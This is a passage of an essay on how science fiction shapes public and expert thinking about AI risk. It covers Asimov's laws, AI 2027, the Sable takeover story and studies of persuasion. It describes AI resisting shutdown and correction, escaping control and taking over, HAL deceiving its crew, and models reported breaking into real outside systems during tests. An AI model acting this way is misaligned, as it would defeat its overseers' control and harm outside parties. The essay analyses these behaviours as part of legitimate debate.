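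The novelist Charles Stross turned the joke into an argument in a 2023 talk, "We're Sorry We Created the Torment Nexus". He said that science fiction writers are entertainers who pick futures that make good stories and borrow many of their ideas from older writers. He argued that technology billionaires read those stories when they were young, and now treat them as plans and have the money to build what they remember. Along with the gadgets, he said, they adopt the stories' old political assumptions.

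On 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI demonstrated a ChatGPT that could converse aloud in a lifelike voice, the company's head, Sam Altman, posted the single word "her", an apparent reference to Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013). In the film, a lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system, voiced by Scarlett Johansson. A week later, Johansson said she had turned down Altman's request to voice ChatGPT and that one of its voices sounded eerily like hers. OpenAI replied that the voice belonged to another actress and that it had never intended a resemblance, but it stopped using the voice.

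The post shows that Altman wanted people to think of the film, but not that OpenAI built the product because of it. Apple put a talking assistant on the iPhone two years before *Her* came out, and any company with a good language model had commercial reasons to make it speak. The film may have influenced the kind of voice OpenAI wanted, which is a smaller claim than Stross's.

*Her* is also an ambiguous warning. The operating system isn't cruel, and it eventually leaves. The film can make viewers uneasy about preferring artificial company to people, but someone who sells such company could see the romance as a promise. Cave and Dihal treat gratification and alienation as two sides of one idea, so a single film can easily convey both.

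Fiction has also supplied words and ideas to people who warn about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known of them, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 in the hope of bringing on "the Singularity", when technology would change too fast for people to follow. Arc notes that the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge had popularised the term. Yudkowsky sided with the machines then, but later changed his mind. If Stross is right that enthusiasts took their goals from novels, some of their opponents also started with ideas from science fiction.

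### What the writers think they did

Science fiction writers disagree about whether fears of superintelligence are sound. Ted Chiang, who wrote the story behind the film *Arrival*, argued in a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News that technology executives who fear it are describing their own companies. He began with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the world in strawberry fields. Chiang wrote that companies that put growth first already pursue one goal and ignore everything else, and that executives can easily imagine a machine doing the same because they run such companies. In a 2023 essay for *The New Yorker*, he compared AI to the consulting firm McKinsey, because managers can use either to carry out unpopular decisions and escape the blame.

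This explains well why the story appeals to executives, but it is a poor reason to dismiss the danger, because someone can reach a correct belief by projecting. Chiang's comparison could even make the danger more plausible. If companies pursue profit at other people's expense despite employing people with consciences, a system they train to pursue their goals might do the same with less restraint. Chiang's real disagreement with the people he criticises is over what to do first. He would start by restraining the companies that exist now.

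James Cameron, who directed *The Terminator*, told the Canadian broadcaster CTV News in 2023, "I warned you guys in 1984, and you didn't listen." In 2025 he told *Rolling Stone* that there was still a danger of a "Terminator-style apocalypse" if people combined AI with weapons systems, including nuclear ones. By then he had joined the board of Stability AI, a company that makes image-generating software. He evidently doesn't see the film as a warning against AI in general, though viewers could reasonably take it that way.

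Fiction now also reaches the AI systems that companies train on text. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic reported in May 2026 that training its models on stories of well-behaved AIs improved the models' behavior, though this is an effect on machines rather than on the public.

### Stories written to persuade

Campaigners have produced their own fiction. In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute and the computer scientist Stuart Russell released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which palm-sized drones recognise their victims' faces and kill them with small explosive charges. Russell appears as himself at the end and tells viewers that the technology is within reach. They wanted the film to build support for a ban on weapons that choose their own human targets. Campaigners showed it to diplomats at a United Nations meeting in Geneva, and it soon had more than two million views online.

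*Slaughterbots* avoids much of what critics dislike in *The Terminator*. Its drones aren't humanoid and don't rebel; they do what their buyers intended. But governments had been discussing such weapons in Geneva since 2014, so the film did not put them on the agenda. Its view count doesn't show whether it changed anyone's mind, and viewers who sought it out may have already opposed the weapons, as many science fiction fans did in Young and Carpenter's survey.

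*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a *scenario*, a detailed story of a possible future written mainly to inform or persuade. Its main author is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In it, a fictional American company uses AI to speed up its own research while racing a Chinese rival, and its systems become misaligned and too capable for the company to supervise. In one ending, the race continues and AI kills humanity, and in the other, the company slows down in time. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wanted to turn vague predictions into a month-by-month sequence that readers could check and dispute.

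In May 2025 the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said that he didn't know, because China might carry on. Rivalry with China is also what drives the characters to disaster in *AI 2027*. Vance may well have held this view before he read the scenario, but his answer shows that a reader can remember the characters' dilemma in a cautionary tale without accepting the author's conclusion.

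Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put a story in the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller in September 2025. Most of the book argues that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent AI safe. In the story, an AI called Sable escapes its developer's control and causes human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't expect events to follow this course. The story is meant for readers who accept the argument in the abstract but can't picture how software could kill anyone.

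The Future of Life Institute has also turned to hopeful fiction. Scientific American describes its worldbuilding competition, in which teams invent futures with friendly AI, and a contest for utopian television scripts. The winning script is set in a town where AI serves everyone equally, but its plot still depends on a once-in-a-generation murder.

### Testing the message

Little is known about whether any of this persuades the public, though two studies come close to testing this. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise people over AI risk. In October 2025, the researchers showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw four at a time and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs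 did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last.

Trippenbach and colleagues think that people avoid reminders of death and ignore dangers with no connection to their own lives. They also think that people underestimate exponential growth, so they expect *AI 2027* to feel unrealistic to many readers. They say that the media attention it received was short-lived. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for these tendencies in the case of AI.

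The test compared slogans, so it can't show what a film or a long scenario would do. Unlike a one-line message about extinction, a story has time to make a remote danger feel personal. The method also only ranks messages, so one that comes last could still move people, and choosing a message in a survey doesn't show that someone would sign anything. The closest thing to a story among the 18 messages was a line from someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt what was real. It scored badly enough to lower the average for mental health messages, but one sentence is too short to be a fair test of storytelling.

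Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35, and then the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event, estimating the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

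People chose from seven ranges, and the median estimate rose by only one, from 50% to 70%. The average rose by only about six percentage points, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

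These people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and half of them already put the danger at about even odds or higher. No comparison group heard a different talk, and Soares was the speaker, a co-author of the book and a co-author of the study. Some of the audience may have felt they ought to agree with him, although the survey was anonymous. Above all, they heard an argument and a discussion rather than a story. To test the effect of fiction, the organisers could have given half of them the chapters about Sable and the other half the book's reasoning without the story, then compared the two groups.

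## Do fictional machines teach the right lesson?

Whether a story about a dangerous machine misleads people depends on what the real danger is, and researchers disagree about that. Those who fear human extinction can make their case without any story. It goes roughly like this:

- Companies are building AI systems that act on their own for long stretches, and they may go on to build systems that outperform people at planning, research and persuasion.
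- Developers can't write down everything people want. They train a system by rewarding behaviour that scores well, and the system may come to pursue something that only happened to go with a good score.
- As Bengio and colleagues point out, staying switched on helps with almost any goal. A system that plans and persuades better than people do might therefore resist correction successfully, and then nobody could repair the original mistake.

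An AI doesn't need consciousness, hatred or a robot body to cause harm. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* lists the belief that it does as a misconception in all three cases. A driverless car that hits a pedestrian does the same damage whether or not it feels anything. People who flood an anthill to build a dam don't hate ants. An AI with an internet connection could make money and pay people to do physical work.

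The computer scientist Yann LeCun, a sceptic, replies that machines will have no innate desire to survive. This is a better reply to the films than to the argument that a machine would avoid being switched off in order to achieve some other goal. Other doubts are harder to answer. Lawfare's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard it is to align an AI with human aims, whether a misaligned one could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book lacks the evidence its title promises, though they have a stake in the matter because critics say their own work will destroy the world. A story about AI is not evidence even if it has no robots in it, and nobody can safely test whether a superhuman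 system would defeat humanity.

The *Terminator* films fit this argument better than their reputation suggests. In the second one, Skynet attacks after its operators panic and try to switch it off, which is a plain example of resistance to correction. Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies* argues that the comparison is fair because the films are about alignment, and notes that people who work on AI safety strongly dislike the comparison. The films are weaker on where Skynet's goals come from. They are weakest on the war, because a machine that needs android infantry and can lose to guerrillas isn't far ahead of humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom once asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, without warning and without a successor. Such a film would not be entertaining. If the researchers are right, Hollywood films make the danger look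 more survivable than it is.

### Where the idea came from

Long before his book, Yudkowsky complained in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) that more than half the time, when he brought up advanced AI, people asked whether he meant something like *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. A novelist has to settle every detail and can never write "I don't know". Someone who begins by asking whether AIs will put people into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has therefore picked one possibility among an enormous number with no reason for choosing it. He thought viewers treated the films as history from another planet without actually believing them, so they answered a proposal to build a very smart AI by saying that this had led to nuclear war last time.

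Yudkowsky also caught himself doing this. In a discussion of brain-computer interfaces, somebody cited a character from a Vernor Vinge novel who had advanced hardware in his head but still wasn't very powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about a fictional person's injuries.

Critics think fiction's influence goes deeper than such slips. The blog post *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* treats people who predict doom as an offshoot of techno-optimism, and traces the whole movement's ideas mainly to postwar science fiction, mostly through films, television and comics. Fiction and research have influenced each other since well before the war. Taylor and Dorin recount that Samuel Butler, who had just read Darwin's *Origin of Species*, published a letter called "Darwin Among the Machines" in a newspaper in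 Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863. He later used the idea of evolving machines in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped found computer science, cited *Erewhon* in a 1951 radio talk in which he said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage.

I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during and after the Second World War, wrote in the 1960s that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". It would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good also influenced fiction. In September 1965 Stanley Kubrick wrote to a colleague that his production was "badly in need of a mad computer expert", according to the BFI's *Stanley Kubrick seeks 'mad computer expert'*. He consulted Good about computing and AI for *2001*,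 according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. Vinge was both a computer scientist and a novelist. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), he suggested that science fiction writers were perhaps the first to feel the problem, because they described specific futures for a living and found they could no longer see past the arrival of superhuman minds.

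So the denials go too far if they mean that fiction played no part. But the argument about training, goals and correction is no weaker or stronger because Turing had read a novel or Butler thought of something like it in 1863. In *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that science fiction authors aren't prophets, "but they also aren't anti-prophets". Their example is nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, though his burned for days instead of exploding all at once. President Roosevelt would have been wrong to dismiss Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard's 1939 letter about an atomic bomb as something out of Wells.

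The history does matter when asking why people examined this danger and not others. A field that took its first examples from novels may have overlooked dangers that wouldn't make a good story.

### What the machine hides

Scholars of AI ethics say that science fiction has drawn attention away from the harms AI already causes. Kate Devlin, who studies how people relate to AI, wrote in *Rogue Drones and Tall Tales* (June 2023) that superintelligence was still science fiction. She wanted headlines about discrimination by facial recognition, about badly paid "ghost workers" who label training data and have to look at violent images, and about the 360,000 gallons of water a day used to cool a medium-sized data centre. Her view that superintelligence was nowhere near is much harder to hold in December 2026, but the ghost workers' wages don't depend on whether she was right about that.

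The best example from Devlin, a critic of doomsday talk, supports both sides. Newspapers had just reported that an American military drone, in a simulation, killed its operator because he kept it from scoring points. The story was false, and a retraction followed. Yet Devlin conceded that it illustrated the alignment problem well, and compared it to King Midas and to Mickey Mouse's unstoppable brooms in *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*. In each case somebody gives a badly worded order and gets what he asked for. Her comparison explains the difficulty of specifying goals more exactly than most films about robots do.

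Devlin and Olivia Belton also wrote a chapter on female robots, "The Measure of a Woman", for the Leverhulme Centre's *AI Narratives*. Fiction's influence may be most practical here, since a company that gives its assistant an obliging woman's voice is making a choice about a current product. In an interview with Plutopia News Network, Devlin traced people's love for chatbots back to Pygmalion, the sculptor of Greek myth who fell in love with his statue, and observed that people fall for chatbots even though they know the software isn't conscious. Correcting their picture of the technology therefore wouldn't be enough to protect them.

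Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell are more concerned with who takes the blame. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems and cited a paper they had written with Angelina McMillan-Major on the dangers of language models. The four replied that the letter steered discussion towards "imagined 'powerful digital minds'", as Fox Business reported in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, attributes AI's harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

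This is a good criticism of the films. Viewers blame Skynet for launching the missiles, but when software wrongly rejects a tenant, people sold it, bought it and decided not to check the results. It is a weaker criticism of the argument for existential risk, which starts with companies building systems they can't fully specify, and of the letter, which asked those same companies to pause training. The two sides disagree about what to demand of the companies. Bender, Gebru and their colleagues wanted transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labour practices, and a pause achieves none of these.

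Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that talk of extinction crowds out those demands among individual readers, but they didn't study parliaments. *Attention on existential risk from AI*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, suggests that the quarrel about distraction is secondary, because people who agreed on the size of each risk would mostly stop arguing about which one was the distraction. That seems right but incomplete, since two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about how much weight to give a possible catastrophe compared with a wrongful arrest last week.

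The philosopher Huw Price answered the charge that AI risk is fantasy in 2012, when he was helping to found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He granted that the worry struck people as flaky, but he thought it was dangerous to dismiss because nobody knew how serious the danger was or when it might arrive. The Future of Life Institute compares modest spending on safety research to home insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire. This reasoning works against anyone who rejects the subject outright, but it doesn't establish how much to spend, and on its own it would also justify research into alien invasion. The case for AI safety research has to rest on the steps of the argument that AI is dangerous, and on evidence for them.

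Hermann reads fictional AI as a metaphor for the human condition and for political questions that have little to do with technology, much as Dihal reads robot revolts as stories about slavery. On this reading, *The Terminator* teaches no lesson about AI. This is often the best way to understand a film, but audiences may still draw lessons about AI from it, and a story about slavery can also contain a sound observation about machines. The experts whom Chubb and colleagues interviewed in 2022 wanted different stories, about what AI can do, the problems it raises and its everyday uses.

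### Asimov's robot on Mercury

Isaac Asimov got closer to engineering than most, and people still cite his Three Laws of Robotics as though they were a proposal. In plain words:

1. A robot may not injure a human, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey humans, unless that would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless that would break the First or Second Law.

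Isaac Asimov's "Runaround" (1942) shows his Three Laws of Robotics failing. Two engineers on Mercury need selenium to repair the equipment that shields them from the sun, and one of them casually tells a robot called Speedy to fetch some. They later find it running in circles around the selenium pool. Gas near the pool would damage Speedy, and its makers had strengthened its instinct for self-preservation because it was so expensive. Near the pool, that instinct overrides the casual order and Speedy retreats, until it is far enough away for the order to take over again.

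A simple formula, with numbers invented for illustration, gives the distance. Let *r* be Speedy's distance from the pool in metres. The order pulls it inwards with a constant strength of 4. The danger pushes it outwards with a strength of 400/*r*, which grows as it gets closer. The two balance where

400/*r* = 4, so *r* = 100.

At 200 metres the push is 2, so Speedy approaches. At 50 metres it is 8, so Speedy retreats. Nothing prevents it from moving sideways, so it circles at 100 metres for ever. An urgent order with a strength of 40 would have brought it to within 10 metres. The engineers try making more of the gas, but that only moves the balance point outwards (in the formula, doubling the danger moves it to 200 metres). Powell then walks out into the deadly sunlight. This puts a human in danger, so the First Law outweighs everything else and Speedy rescues him.

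The laws as written would not produce this deadlock. They rank obedience above self-preservation, so a robot that followed them strictly would have walked into the gas. Speedy gets stuck because its makers turned the ranking into weights and then increased the weight on self-preservation to protect their investment. They did not intend the deadlock, which happens even though every part of the robot works.

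As a design for real machines, the laws fail for several reasons. They don't define harm, so a robot might count surgery as harm, and in another of Asimov's stories a robot lies because the truth would hurt. The duty not to allow harm has no limit, since someone is always coming to harm somewhere, and it offers no guidance when a robot can save only one of two people. Vinge doubted built-in rules because he thought any strict enough to work would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. Most importantly, developers don't program a modern AI system by writing laws for it to execute. They adjust billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well. They can show it a rule, but its obedience is a learned tendency that may fail under pressure. The European Parliament had good reason to address the laws to designers and operators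 instead of to robots.

In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) tested whether giving an AI rules brings its decisions closer to human judgement. They had Google's Gemini recall 824 works, mostly science fiction, and turn the machines' decisions into questions with several possible answers. Three people judged a sample of 264 answers, and the main results cover the 189 on which they fully agreed. The machines' original decisions matched human judgement only 21.2% of the time. Gemini's matched it 79.4% of the time without rules and 91.0% with the Three Laws, although the question was vaguer without rules. A single instruction to do what is best for humanity also scored 91.0%.

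That tie suggests that Gemini already had an understanding of harm and hardly needed Asimov's wording. The wording mattered more when the researchers told the model to swap good and bad. Its score then fell to 70.9% with the Three Laws and to 44.4% with the single instruction. A version of the laws that Gemini had amended scored 95.8% in the normal test, the best result in the paper, but only 45.0% with the swap instruction, well below the original laws.

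The researchers also had Gemini classify why machines make bad decisions, across about 13,000 moments in 783 works. Misread instructions were the most common reason (14.8%), followed by cold calculation of the greater good (14.6%) and conflicting goals (11.9%). Self-preservation accounted for 5.1%, and malice was not among the ten most common reasons. If that is roughly right, science fiction as a whole is much closer to the researchers' argument than its most famous villains are. But Gemini classified the works without access to the works themselves, and it wrongly described Skynet as trying to save the planet, when Skynet's motive was to save itself. It may have made other villains seem more reasonable too.

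Sermanet and colleagues go further. Because Gemini understood that nobody who asks for paperclips wants humanity turned into paperclips, they conclude that an AI clumsy enough to make that mistake is unlikely ever to become broadly powerful. But a system can understand what people want and still pursue something else, and choosing the right answer in a test is much easier than acting on it halfway through a long task. In September 2026 Anthropic reported, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, that its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. It judged that they had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real, but it found no attempt at concealment in those cases. This behavior is closer to that of Mickey Mouse's brooms than to that of Skynet or HAL, which lies to its crew.

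### Counting the misses

Defenders of science fiction could claim the brooms as a success. Sarah Dillon and Claire Craig, a former British government science adviser, make a more careful case in their book *Storylistening* (2021). They argue that stories can serve as evidence in public decisions, alongside science, because a story can model a situation and help people anticipate what might follow. Nina Beguš, in *Artificial Humanities* (2025), wants developers to use fiction while they design. Her central example is Pygmalion. Joseph Weizenbaum named his 1960s chatbot ELIZA after the flower-seller who learns to speak like a duchess in Shaw's *Pygmalion*. People confided in the program although it did little more than turn their own words into questions.

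Such examples are weak evidence of foresight because someone chose them afterwards. If writers produce 10,000 stories about the future and each has one chance in a thousand of coming true by luck, about ten will look prophetic. To measure foresight fairly, researchers would have to fix the list of works first, write down what each one predicts and by when, and have people who don't know why a work is on the list mark the hits and misses. They would also need to compare the results with experts' predictions, because experts have a poor record too. The physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Szilard thought of the chain reaction.

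Even then, some hits would be hard to score. Wells foresaw the atomic bomb but got the explosion wrong. He had taken the physics from the chemist Frederick Soddy, and Szilard had read the novel before he had his idea, so the book borrowed from science and may have contributed to it. A prediction can also succeed by inspiring people to fulfil it, which isn't foresight. Wolfram (2018), in *Learning about the Future from 2001*, compares Kubrick's film with the following fifty years and admits that people it had influenced, including him, built some of what came true. His question-answering program, Wolfram|Alpha, pays homage to *2001* in its failure message.

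Stories also rarely give odds. In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Anyone can check that forecast, but a novelist has to choose a single year. *2001* has a talking computer, but it also has Pan Am flights to a space station, and the airline went out of business in 1991. "Runaround" puts its robot on Mercury in 2015. That forecast was wrong, but the story's account of how two reasonable instructions can cancel each other out doesn't depend on the date. If defenders treat such stories as thought experiments, the wrong predictions hardly matter, but then they can't offer the correct ones as proof.
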